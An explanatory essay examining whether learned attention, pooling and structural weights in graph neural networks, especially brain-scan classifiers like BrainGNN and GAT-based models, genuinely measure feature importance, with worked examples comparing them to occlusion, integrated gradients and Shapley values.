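# Do Learned Attention and Pooling Weights in Graph Neural Networks Measure Feature Importance?

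## The claim and the models it concerns

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, edges that join some of them, and a list of numbers, called features, describing each node. Chemists use GNNs to predict how molecules behave, and neuroscientists use them to distinguish patients' brain scans from those of healthy people. Some GNNs contain a layer that learns one weight per node, edge or feature. Users often treat the inputs with the largest weights as the most important to the prediction, and in medicine they sometimes propose those inputs as disease markers.

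*DAGMNet* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, a GNN-based autism classifier trained on the scans of 871 people, 403 of them with autism, with a reported accuracy of 91.59%. One layer computes a number between 0 and 1 for every brain region and multiplies the region's features by it. Wang and colleagues call these numbers node importance coefficients. They averaged the coefficients, ranked the regions, and proposed the top ten as candidate biomarkers, including the amygdala, hippocampus and insula. As support, they cited earlier studies that had found abnormalities in the same regions. When they removed the layer, accuracy fell to 87.63%. This is decent evidence that the layer helps the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the layer ranks the regions correctly.

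Whether such a ranking is trustworthy depends on what goes into the layer and how the model then uses the layer's output.

### From a scan to a prediction

To build a brain graph, researchers use a map called an atlas to divide the brain into regions of interest (ROIs), and treat each ROI as a node. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative analysis of schizophrenia patients using graph convolutional networks*, used an atlas of 90 regions. They described each node by up to six numbers, called node features, such as the region's volume of grey matter and the strength of its slow spontaneous activity. For the edges of one type of graph, they correlated the average activity of every pair of regions over the course of a functional MRI scan, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, and kept the strongest 10% of the pairs (about 400 out of 4,005). Each person becomes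 one graph, with the same 90 nodes as everybody else's graph but different features and edges. Other groups describe a node by its connection profile, which lists its correlations with all the other regions.

The network then updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours. This step is message passing, and most versions of it fit one formula:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(U^{(l)} h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_{ij}\, W^{(l)} h_j^{(l)}\Big)$$

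Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$, the vector that the network holds for it after $l$ layers, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's raw features. $N(i)$ is the set of nodes joined to $i$. The matrices $U^{(l)}$ and $W^{(l)}$ are learned during training, and the coefficient $a_{ij}$ scales the message from node $j$ to node $i$. Some networks fix $a_{ij}$ in advance from the edges, while others compute it from the data.

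The outer function $\sigma$, called the activation, is nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose each representation is a single number, $U$ and $W$ both equal 1, and every message has the coefficient 0.5. A node with value 1 and neighbours 2 and 4 gets $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$, and ReLU outputs 4. If the second neighbour is −6 instead, the sum is $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$, and ReLU outputs 0. It would also output 0 if that neighbour were −60. Models use activations because without them, any number of stacked layers with fixed coefficients would reduce to a single linear formula.

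After one layer, a node's representation contains information from its direct neighbours, and after two layers, from its neighbours' neighbours. To classify the whole graph, the network must combine all the node representations into one vector, for instance by averaging them. Chen and colleagues take both the average and the maximum at three depths and add up the results. A few ordinary neural-network layers then turn the resulting vector into the graph-level prediction, which is the probability that the scan belongs to a patient.

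### Explanations built in and explanations added later

A network's predicted probability comes without an explanation. Researchers obtain explanations in two ways, which *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes by when the explanation is produced. A self-interpretable GNN, such as Wang and colleagues' autism classifier, outputs importance scores, or a subgraph that supposedly determines the decision, together with its prediction. Post-hoc attribution uses a separate procedure to compute the scores after the network has been trained. The simplest such procedure is occlusion, which blanks out one region, runs the network again, and records how much the output changes. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input (say, the average healthy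 scan) to the actual one. GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that is enough to preserve the network's prediction.

Under this definition, "self-interpretable" describes only where an explanation comes from, and an explanation from inside the network can still be wrong. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reserve "inherently interpretable" for models whose computation a person can follow, such as sparse linear models and shallow decision trees. They consider a deep network that outputs explanations alongside its predictions to be a black box with an added feature, and they say its explanations still need checking by post-hoc methods. Chan and colleagues place attention scores and graph pooling in a middle category, the "grey box".

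### The argument

The objection to reading learned weights as feature importance comes from Chan and colleagues' systematic review of 65 studies of psychiatric disorders. They posted the review in 2024, and *NeuroImage* published a version in October 2025. The argument takes up only a few sentences and runs roughly as follows.

1. In a linear model whose features share one scale, it is sensible to read a feature's coefficient as its importance.
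2. Many self-interpretable GNNs learn weights whose dimensions match those of the input (one per region, for instance), and researchers read these weights in the same way.
3. In these GNNs, nonlinear functions transform both what enters the layer that holds the weights and what leaves it.
4. So there is little guarantee that a node with a higher weight contributes more to the model's final decision.

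The claim is least contentious in its starting point, linear models. If $f(x) = a_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i$, then raising $x_i$ by one unit changes the output by $a_i$, whatever the values of the other features. Even in this case, treating the weights as measures of importance requires more than a shared scale. Rahman and colleagues note that linear weights depend heavily on how researchers preprocessed the data and which features they selected.

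Researchers carry this habit over to GNNs, and examples are easy to find. Li, Zhou and Duncan (2020), in *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis*, designed their pooling layers so that a reader could infer from the scores which brain regions identify a disease, and used autism as the test case. Chen and colleagues listed the ten regions that stood out in their pooling layers for schizophrenia. *Hierarchical sparse spatiotemporal graph neural network for brain graph classification* describes a variant that counts how often each of 200 regions survives a layer that discards some of them, and treats the five that survive most often as the important ones for diagnosis.

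Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, trace the habit back to linear regression and write the neural version in a form that shows where it departs from the original:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, x_i + \phi_0, \qquad x = h(r)$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ now vary with the input, so each scan can have its own set. More importantly, they multiply $x_i$, a feature that a function $h$ extracts from the raw data $r$. In a linear regression on raw measurements, $h$ is the identity, so the coefficient of $x_i$ is the coefficient of the measurement. In a GNN, $h$ may be several layers deep. The formula also ends with a sum, whereas many GNNs apply further layers after it.

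Yan, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *HDGNN-Mamba2*, tested a network for classifying depression on 533 people. It is the clearest example of how much processing can surround the weights. Each brain graph has 264 regions. The first layers process each region's signal over time, and a graph convolution (a form of message passing) and an activation follow. Yan and colleagues connect every region to every other and use the strength of the correlation as the edge weight, so a single round of message passing puts a little of the other 263 regions into each region's representation. The pooling layer scores the regions only after this step, then keeps the ten with the highest scores and drops the other 254. The ten go through another graph convolution, an exchange with the time-based features, a second graph in which the nodes are people, and a classifier.

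A region that the pooling layer drops has already passed some of its signal to the ten regions the layer keeps, so it can influence the diagnosis without appearing on the list. The row labelled "thalamus" keeps its place in the table, but its numbers no longer describe the thalamus alone. Chan and colleagues similarly write that such representations may still seem to correspond to individual ROIs although people cannot currently understand them. They attribute this to nonlinear functions, but the blending would happen even in a GNN with every activation function removed, so the problem is somewhat broader than they state.

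Later layers can also make the weights a poor guide to importance. Ji and colleagues describe this problem in networks trained with a penalty on large input-feature weights, which is meant to leave only the important features. They explain that a feature with a minuscule weight may still affect the output significantly because several nonlinear layers follow. For example, a weight of 0.01 that later layers multiply by 500 has more effect than a weight of 0.9 that they multiply by 2.

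### What the conclusion leaves open

Chan and colleagues argue only against the fairly strong claim that learned weights are guaranteed to track importance. They do not claim that the weights never track it, or even that they usually fail to. The four steps leave open the possibility that a network has nonlinear functions on both sides of its attention layer and still, after training, gives the highest weights to the edges it relies on most.

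In at least one case, learned attention weights seem to reflect what a network uses. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* studies a graph attention network in which the coefficients $a_{ij}$ are learned attention weights. The network uses recordings made with near-infrared light to classify people as healthy controls, patients with mild cognitive impairment or patients with Alzheimer's disease. When the study removed the 10% of edges with the highest attention weights, the macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally) fell by 0.231. Removing the same number of edges at random lowered it by only 0.026 on average. This large gap suggests that the weights are related to what the network uses. But the test is coarse. It compares the top tenth as a block with a random tenth, so it doesn't show whether the edge ranked first matters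 more than the edge ranked fortieth, and a short list of biomarkers depends on such distinctions.

If the matter is open in general, each network needs its own evidence, and Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to get it. Researchers could test a method on graphs where the right answer is known, such as those in MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules. Methods built specifically for brains will not run on molecules, so for those they suggest synthetic data with a known answer built in. Researchers could also run post-hoc methods on the self-interpretable network and check how far the results agree with the network's own explanations. All of these are stricter than the usual practice of finding earlier papers that name the same regions, as Wang and colleagues did for their ten.

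### The case for reading the weights

The best argument for reading the weights as feature importance is that they take part in the computation. In Wang and colleagues' network, the coefficient for the amygdala multiplies the amygdala's features, and if it were zero, those features would not reach the next convolution. A post-hoc score comes from a procedure that probes the network from outside, and the network would make the same predictions whether or not anyone ran that procedure. Ji and colleagues base their case for built-in explanation mainly on this difference, and they add that post-hoc methods often capture poorly how a trained network processes its inputs.

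Learned weights also take less computation to obtain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that self-interpretable methods have "a clear advantage" because they need no separate attributor, which sometimes requires training another deep network. A single run of the model produces the weights, whereas occlusion on a graph of 264 regions takes 264 extra runs per person. Exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible combination of the others, would take $2^{264}$ runs, so in practice everyone approximates them.

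Post-hoc methods also do not provide a settled standard for judging the learned weights. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which different attribution methods produced different results for the same trained network. When a learned weight and a post-hoc score disagree, it is not obvious which is wrong.

A weight can take part in a computation without measuring a contribution to its result. Every parameter in a network takes part, but nobody proposes reading importance from an arbitrary one in the middle. Attention and pooling weights differ in that each is labelled with a region or an edge, but the blending of representations makes that label less reliable. Ji and colleagues favour self-interpretable networks, yet they concede that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee meaningful attributions unless the designer also constrains what it can learn. Some of the people building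 these classifiers have also become more cautious. Yan and colleagues call their ten regions "model-attributed regions" and state that they should not be taken for independently validated biomarkers. They name occlusion and integrated gradients as checks for future work.

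## Attention, pooling and structural weights

Chan and colleagues group self-interpretable GNNs by which part of the model provides the explanation. Attention layers compute one number per edge or node, and pooling layers compute one per node. Structural weights are parameters that the designer has tied to something identifiable, such as a group of genes.

Most of these weights have the same training signal, which is the prediction error. Training compares the network's predicted probabilities with the correct labels, usually through a loss called cross-entropy, which is large when the right answer got a low probability. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An input therefore tends to end up with a high weight if that helped the predictions on the training data. But cross-entropy contains no term for whether the weights rank the inputs correctly,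 so a network can give a large weight to a region that barely affects the output without any penalty. (Information-constrained masks are an exception, because their loss also limits how much of the input passes through.)

### Attention weights on edges

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the graph attention network (GAT) and tested it on tasks such as sorting 2,708 documents into seven classes by their words and citations. A GAT layer is a form of message passing that computes the coefficient $a_{ij}$ from the data. It begins by scoring each edge:

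$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(v^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

Here $i$ is the receiving node and $j$ the neighbour that sends the message. The matrix $W$ transforms both representations, $\|$ joins the two results end to end, and the learned vector $v$ turns the joined vector into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax then converts the scores into weights, and the layer uses these to average the neighbours:

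$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} a_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

Each node counts as one of its own neighbours. After training, $v$ and $W$ stay fixed, and only the weights vary from scan to scan.

The softmax makes all the weights positive, so a weight can't show whether a neighbour pushes the prediction towards a diagnosis or away from it. It also makes the weights in each neighbourhood sum to 1. Veličković and colleagues normalised the weights this way to make them easy to compare across nodes, but this only partly works because the average weight depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The average is 0.25 in a neighbourhood of four and 0.025 in a neighbourhood of forty, so a weight of 0.1 is low in the first and high in the second. Ranking all the edges of a graph by attention weight therefore tends to favour edges that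 lead into nodes with few connections.

Veličković and colleagues describe $e_{ij}$ as the importance of node $j$'s features to node $i$, a narrower idea than importance to the network's final output. They say only that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

In practice a GAT layer runs several copies of this computation, called heads, each with its own $W$ and $v$. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the final layer. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads stabilised training. But it also makes it harder to get one importance score per edge, since a network with two layers of eight heads has 16 weights for every edge. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, consider combining these weights far from trivial, and Chan and colleagues say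 it is unclear how to reconcile findings from different heads.

### Why GAT ranks neighbours in one order

In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021), Brody, Alon and Yahav proved that a GAT head ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. The proof is short. Cut $v$ into the half that multiplies $W h_i$ and the half that multiplies $W h_j$, and the score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j)$$

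where $r_i$ depends only on the receiving node and $s_j$ only on the neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_j$ gets the largest weight, whatever $r_i$ is.

Suppose three neighbours have $s$ values of 2, 1 and −1. A receiving node with $r = 0$ gives them weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. A receiving node with $r = -3$ gives them weights of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, which are more even but in the same order. Once $r$ is large enough to make $r + s$ positive for every neighbour, increasing it further does not change the weights, because adding the same constant to every score leaves a softmax unchanged.

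Brody and colleagues call this static attention. In a brain graph, within a single head and a single scan, one region gets the top weight from every region connected to it. A GAT head would produce a pattern like this on any data, so the pattern does not by itself show that the region is a hub of the disorder. The order can still differ between heads and between scans, since $s_j$ depends on the neighbour's representation.

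Their remedy, GATv2, changes the order of operations so that the learned vector comes after the nonlinearity:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

This is enough to let the ranking depend on the receiving node. For example, if representations are single numbers, $W$ can output the two differences $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$. With $v = (-1, -1)$, the score is then $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, which is highest for the neighbour most similar to the receiver. When the receiver has value 1, a neighbour with value 1 scores higher than a neighbour with value 5. When the receiver has value 5, the order is reversed, which is impossible in a GAT head.

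Brody and colleagues built a matching task to show the difference. Half the nodes in each graph hold a letter and a number, and the other half hold only a letter. The network must fill in each missing number by finding the node with the same letter. A GAT with one head failed to fit even the training data at any size they tried. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 different letters.

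GATv2 allows rankings that depend on the receiver, but training does not always produce them. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, studied the version in a popular software library, which uses separate matrices for the receiver and the neighbour. LeakyReLU acts on several numbers per edge. If one of those numbers has the same sign for all of a node's neighbours, the receiver's part of it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. That part of the receiver's matrix then gets no training signal. In bad cases the matrix keeps its random starting values throughout training, and the attention ignores the receiving node. The risk is greater in small, sparse graphs, such as traffic scenes, than in graphs with many nodes or edges. It is probably lower for brain graphs,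 which usually have dozens or hundreds of nodes.

### Attention over all nodes

Attention can also produce the summary of the whole graph. Instead of a plain average of the node representations, the network computes a weighted one:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(f(h_i))}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(f(h_k))}$$

The function $f$ is a learned linear map that gives each node a score, and the softmax now runs over every node in the graph.

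*Identification of Young High-Functioning Autism Individuals Based on Functional Connectome* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used this readout to classify 130 autistic people and 173 controls. Each graph has 200 regions, so the average weight is 0.005. A region's raw features only identify the region, and all information specific to the person comes from the edge strengths.

Yang and colleagues put a readout after each of four message-passing layers, passed each summary through a linear layer and added up the results. Every region therefore has four weights per scan. They trained the network on cross-entropy alone, and it reached a mean accuracy of 70.63%. They counted a region as salient if its weight ranked in the top 50 in more than five of ten training runs. They did this separately for each layer and for the autism and control groups, which gave four lists per group.

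### Top-k pooling

Top-k pooling removes many or most of the regions, whereas an attention readout gives every region at least a small share in the summary. Gao and Ji designed the version of top-k pooling that brain researchers adapted in *Graph U-Nets* (2019). Li, Zhou and colleagues built on it in *BrainGNN* (2021), which extends their pooling work from 2020. Their layer, R-pool, follows a round of message passing and has four steps.

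1. Project each node's representation onto a learned vector $w$, which gives one number per node: $y_i = h_i^\top w / \|w\|$.
2. Standardise these numbers within the scan by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then squash each result $\tilde{y}_i$ with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1: $g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\tilde{y}_i)$.
3. Keep the $k$ nodes with the highest scores and drop the rest, along with their edges.
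4. Multiply each surviving node's representation by its $g_i$.

In a small example with $w = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $k = 2$, four nodes have two features each. Their projections onto $w$ have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

| Node | Representation | Projection $y_i$ | Standardised $\tilde{y}_i$ | Sigmoid $g_i$ | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 5) | 5 | 1.34 | 0.79 | (7.9, 4.0) |
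| B | (6, 3) | 3 | 0.45 | 0.61 | (3.7, 1.8) |
| C | (5, 5) | 1 | −0.45 | 0.39 | dropped |
| D | (10, 15) | −1 | −1.34 | 0.21 | dropped |

Node D has the largest representation, but the layer drops it because the score measures only how far a representation extends along $w$. Whether a node is kept also depends on the other nodes' scores. If C's representation were (9, 5), its projection would be 4.2, and C would take B's place even though B had not changed.

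BrainGNN keeps half of the nodes at each of its two pooling layers, so the 84 regions in its autism data become 42 and then 21. After each pooling layer, the network computes the mean and maximum of every feature over the remaining nodes. In the example, the means are about (5.8, 2.9) and the maxima (7.9, 4.0). Both maxima come from node A, so node B affects the summary only through the means.

The layer can learn $w$ only because it multiplies the survivors by their scores. A small change in $w$ usually leaves the same nodes on top, so selection alone provides no gradient for learning $w$. Gao and Ji explain that the scaling makes the output change smoothly with $w$. But in their version, which doesn't standardise the scores, the gradient of the prediction loss reaches $w$ only through the survivors, so no training step directly compares keeping B with keeping C. Standardising lets the dropped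 nodes influence the survivors' scores through the mean and standard deviation, but it doesn't add a direct comparison either.

Gao and Ji describe the projection as a measure of how much of a node's information remains along $w$. They keep the nodes with the highest values to preserve as much of the original graph as possible, which is a different goal from finding the causes of a prediction. The squashing step is also a design choice. Without standardisation, the sigmoid would give A and B nearly equal scores of 0.99 and 0.95. *Learning Graph Pooling and Hybrid Convolutional Operations for Text Representations* (2019) describes a variant that ranks nodes by the absolute value of the projection, under which C and D would tie.

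The vector $w$ is fixed after training, but the nodes it selects depend on the input. *Multiscale Graph Neural Network Autoencoders for Interpretable Scientific Machine Learning* (2023) applies top-k pooling to graphs whose nodes are fixed points in physical space, and the set of selected points changes as the data change over time. Similarly, pooling can keep different regions for two patients. This is awkward for researchers who want a single list of biomarkers for a disorder.

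### The extra loss terms in BrainGNN

Li and colleagues addressed this by adding terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \sum_l L_{\text{unit}}^{(l)} + \lambda_1 \sum_l L_{\text{TPK}}^{(l)} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{GLC}}$$

The sums run over the pooling layers, and $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy. The unit loss, $(\|w\| - 1)^2$, keeps the length of $w$ near 1. It is included because doubling $w$ would leave every score unchanged, so the data cannot determine that length.

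The top-k pooling loss (TPK) pushes the scores of kept and dropped nodes apart. For one scan with $N$ nodes it is

$$L_{\text{TPK}} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \log g_i + \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} \log (1 - g_i)\Big)$$

Li and colleagues want scores that are ideally near 1 for the kept nodes and near 0 for the others. They report that the two groups separate clearly over 100 rounds of training, and conclude that the selected regions have significantly higher importance scores. But the loss term that encourages this separation doesn't use the diagnosis. It raises the scores of whichever nodes currently rank highest, so the gap would tend to grow even if the selection were poor.

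The ideal is also unreachable under the published formulas, because standardised scores always have a standard deviation of 1 and so can't all move far from zero. When the layer keeps half the nodes, the loss is lowest if every kept node has a score of 0.73 and every dropped node has a score of 0.27. The loss is then 0.31, compared with 0.36 in the four-node example. On its own, this term therefore favours equal scores among the kept nodes, which is unhelpful for ranking them.

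The group-level consistency loss (GLC) makes scans from the same class agree:

$$L_{\text{GLC}} = \sum_{c} \sum_{m, n \in c} \|\tilde{y}_m - \tilde{y}_n\|^2$$

Here $c$ is a class, such as autism, and $\tilde{y}_m$ lists the standardised scores of all the regions in scan $m$. If a region scores 1.5 in one patient and 0.5 in another, that pair of scores adds 1 to the sum each time it appears. Li and colleagues apply the term only at the first pooling layer, because the nodes that survive it may be different regions in different people.

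A large $\lambda_2$ produces one list per class, a small one lets each person's list vary, and the researcher chooses the value. With $\lambda_1$ at zero, validation accuracy on the autism data was stable for $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 0.5 and fell at 1, and Li and colleagues settled on 0.1 for both settings. Since quite different values of $\lambda_2$ gave similar accuracy, the data provide little evidence about how uniform the lists should be. Agreement between patients in a network trained this way is partly a result of the loss, so it is not independent evidence that the regions matter.

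### Structural weights

The network computes attention weights and pooling scores separately for each graph, as outputs of a layer. Structural weights are parameters of the network, so they are the same for every graph.

BrainGNN contains some of these too. In an ordinary message-passing layer, all nodes share one matrix $W$. Li and colleagues give each region its own matrix, mixed from eight shared ones:

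$$W_i = \sum_{u=1}^{8} \max(m_{iu}, 0)\, B_u + b$$

The learned number $m_{iu}$ is region $i$'s membership score in community $u$, $B_u$ is the community's matrix, and $b$ is a constant that all regions share. On the autism data, separate matrices for all 84 regions would need 112,896 parameters in the first layer, while this scheme needs 11,424, excluding $b$. Li and colleagues assign a region to a community when its membership score is more than one standard deviation above the region's average. Although the prediction loss helps to train the scores, they show which regions the network processes similarly and don't directly measure how much any region matters to the prediction.

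Feng, You and colleagues (2022), in *KerGNNs*, made the learned parameters into small graphs. Each of these graph filters has trainable edges and trainable node features. To update node $i$, the network takes the subgraph $G_i$ centred on it and compares that subgraph with every filter:

$$h_i' = \big(K(G_i, F_1),\ \ldots,\ K(G_i, F_M)\big)$$

The comparison function $K$ is a random walk kernel, which measures similarity by matching walks (routes from node to node along edges) that the two graphs share. So the new representation is a list of similarities, one per filter. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that KerGNN's filters have continuous edges and features and that its kernel is differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust the filters.

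Researchers can draw a trained filter and inspect it, much as computer-vision researchers inspect the patterns that image filters respond to. Feng and colleagues say the filters reveal local structures in the dataset. This claim concerns which patterns the network compares its input with, not how much each one matters. *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021), which describes a closely related design, measures importance separately by setting one filter's response to zero and measuring the loss again. It treats the filters whose removal changes the loss most as the significant ones.

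In the factor graph neural network, every hidden unit has a name. Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Incorporating Biological Knowledge with Factor Graph Neural Network for Interpretable Deep Learning*, used the activity of 5,000 genes to predict properties of tumours. Each hidden unit stands for a term in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that assigns genes to biological processes, functions and parts of the cell. A gene connects to a unit only if the catalogue lists it under that term. In the simplest version,

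$$f_j = \phi_j(\{x_i : i \in D_j\}), \qquad y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of gene $i$, $D_j$ is the set of genes under term $j$, and $\phi_j$ is a small neural network. The last layer is linear, and Ma and Zhang rank the terms by the absolute size of $\beta_j$. In a network that tells kidney tumours from normal tissue, most of the 2,678 weights ended up small. The top ten ranged only from 0.045 to 0.058, so their order may not mean much.

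In the deeper version of the network, the unit names become less reliable, as region labels do after message passing. Ma and Zhang stack layers that alternate between genes and terms, so a unit can receive information about genes that the catalogue never listed under it. This version also has what Ma and Zhang call attention matrices, but an algorithm computes these from the wiring alone, so they are not learned attention weights.

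Ma and Zhang also tried assigning genes to terms at random. The F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.566 to 0.539 on lung cancer and from 0.563 to 0.532 on kidney cancer, though they say the network performed much worse. On lung cancer, the network with random assignments still beat all five other models they tested. A network whose units have meaningless names can evidently predict almost as well, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a unit represents the process it is named after.

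Dai, Shan and Zheng (2023) later extended the idea in *Biological Factor Regulatory Neural Network* by including known interactions between genes and between proteins, and the larger pathways they belong to. Chan and colleagues suggest a version for brain scans in which regions feed into units that represent known functional modules, but they found no study that had applied a factor graph network to functional MRI.

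### The weights side by side

Under "training signal", "prediction" means that the prediction loss alone trains the weight.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Normalisation | Varies with the input? | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT attention | A neighbour's transformed representation | Softmax; sums to 1 over each node's neighbours | Yes, but each head has one order of neighbours per graph | Prediction |
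| GATv2 attention | A neighbour's transformed representation | Softmax; sums to 1 over each node's neighbours | Yes, and the order can depend on the receiving node | Prediction |
| Attention readout (Yang and colleagues) | A node's representation in the graph summary | Softmax; sums to 1 over all nodes | Yes | Prediction |
| Top-k score (Gao and Ji) | A surviving node's representation | Sigmoid on each node separately | Yes, though the projection vector is fixed | Prediction |
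| R-pool score (Li and colleagues) | A surviving node's representation | Standardised across the scan, then sigmoid | Yes, though the projection vector is fixed | Prediction, separation of scores, and agreement within a class |
| Community membership (Li and colleagues) | A shared matrix that forms part of the region's own | Negative values become zero | No | Prediction, plus the pooling terms |
| KerGNN filter | Nothing directly; the network compares it with each node's subgraph | None across filters | No, but the responses do | Prediction |
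| Final weight in the factor graph network | The value of a named unit | None | No, but the unit's value does | Prediction |

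## What importance means, and when a linear coefficient measures it

Chan and colleagues assume that coefficients measure importance in a linear model whose features share a scale. Whether this is true depends on what "importance" means, and researchers use the word in at least five senses.

### Five senses of importance

Let $f$ be a trained model, $x$ an input (one person's scan, say) and $x_i$ one feature of that input.

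1. Local sensitivity is the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed.
2. Contribution is the share of the output that a method assigns to $x_i$, relative to a baseline input $x'$. The shares of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
3. Necessity means that the prediction changes when $x_i$ changes.
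4. Sufficiency means that the prediction stays the same when everything except $x_i$ changes.
5. Association means that the values of $x_i$ in the data carry information about the true outcome. For example, patients may tend to have higher values than healthy people.

Sensitivity, contribution, necessity and sufficiency are properties of the model, while association is a property of the data and exists whether or not anyone trains a model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) similarly distinguishes influence on a model's decision from statistical relation to the target. The distinction matters in brain imaging because a disease marker must be associated with the disease, but a model can depend heavily on a region that is not associated with it.

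### The function "x1 or x2"

The five senses come apart on a tiny example. Let $f$ output 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this function with one ReLU, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The number inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU still outputs 0 if either input changes slightly, and both gradients are zero. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so deleting it doesn't change the output, and the same is true of $x_2$. Neither input is necessary, but each is sufficient, because it keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of the other input. The output falls to 0 only when both are deleted.

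Someone who deleted the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the function depends only on those two. Similarly, if a network can recognise a disorder in a brain graph from either the left or the right amygdala alone, occluding one region at a time gives both a score of zero.

Whether $x_1$ is associated with the outcome depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as the function. If the outcome is "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and the inputs are independent coin flips, the outcome is 1 in every case with $x_1 = 1$ and in half the cases with $x_1 = 0$, so the two are clearly associated. If $x_2$ is 1 for everybody in the data, the outcome is always 1 and $x_1$ has no association with it.

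*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for graphs, using a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edges. In a graph with several edges, any one edge is enough to justify the answer "yes", but removing it doesn't change the answer. An explanation that shows one edge is therefore fully sufficient but not at all necessary.

### Two ways to divide an output into contributions

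Integrated gradients deals with the zero gradient at (1, 1) by looking at the whole route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$" with the baseline (0, 0), both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the route. Each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the two inputs add up to 1, and 0 after that. The integral is 0.5, so each input gets half of the change from 0 to 1.

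The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much the output changes when $x_i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

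$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set that joined before $x_i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the features can join in two orders. If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets one half, the same as with integrated gradients.

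*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution does not fall when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases the feature's effect in every combination. These properties don't settle what a contribution is, because integrated gradients has its own list of properties and sometimes gives different numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is smaller along the whole path from the baseline, while the Shapley values are one half each. They admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

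The scores also depend on the baseline. If it is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), "$x_1$ or $x_2$" already outputs 1 at the baseline, so there is no change in output to divide between the inputs, and both methods score both inputs zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline according to what one wants to measure differences against. For a diagnostic network, the average healthy scan is a reasonable choice, but the scores then describe how a patient differs from that average, and a different reference group would give different scores.

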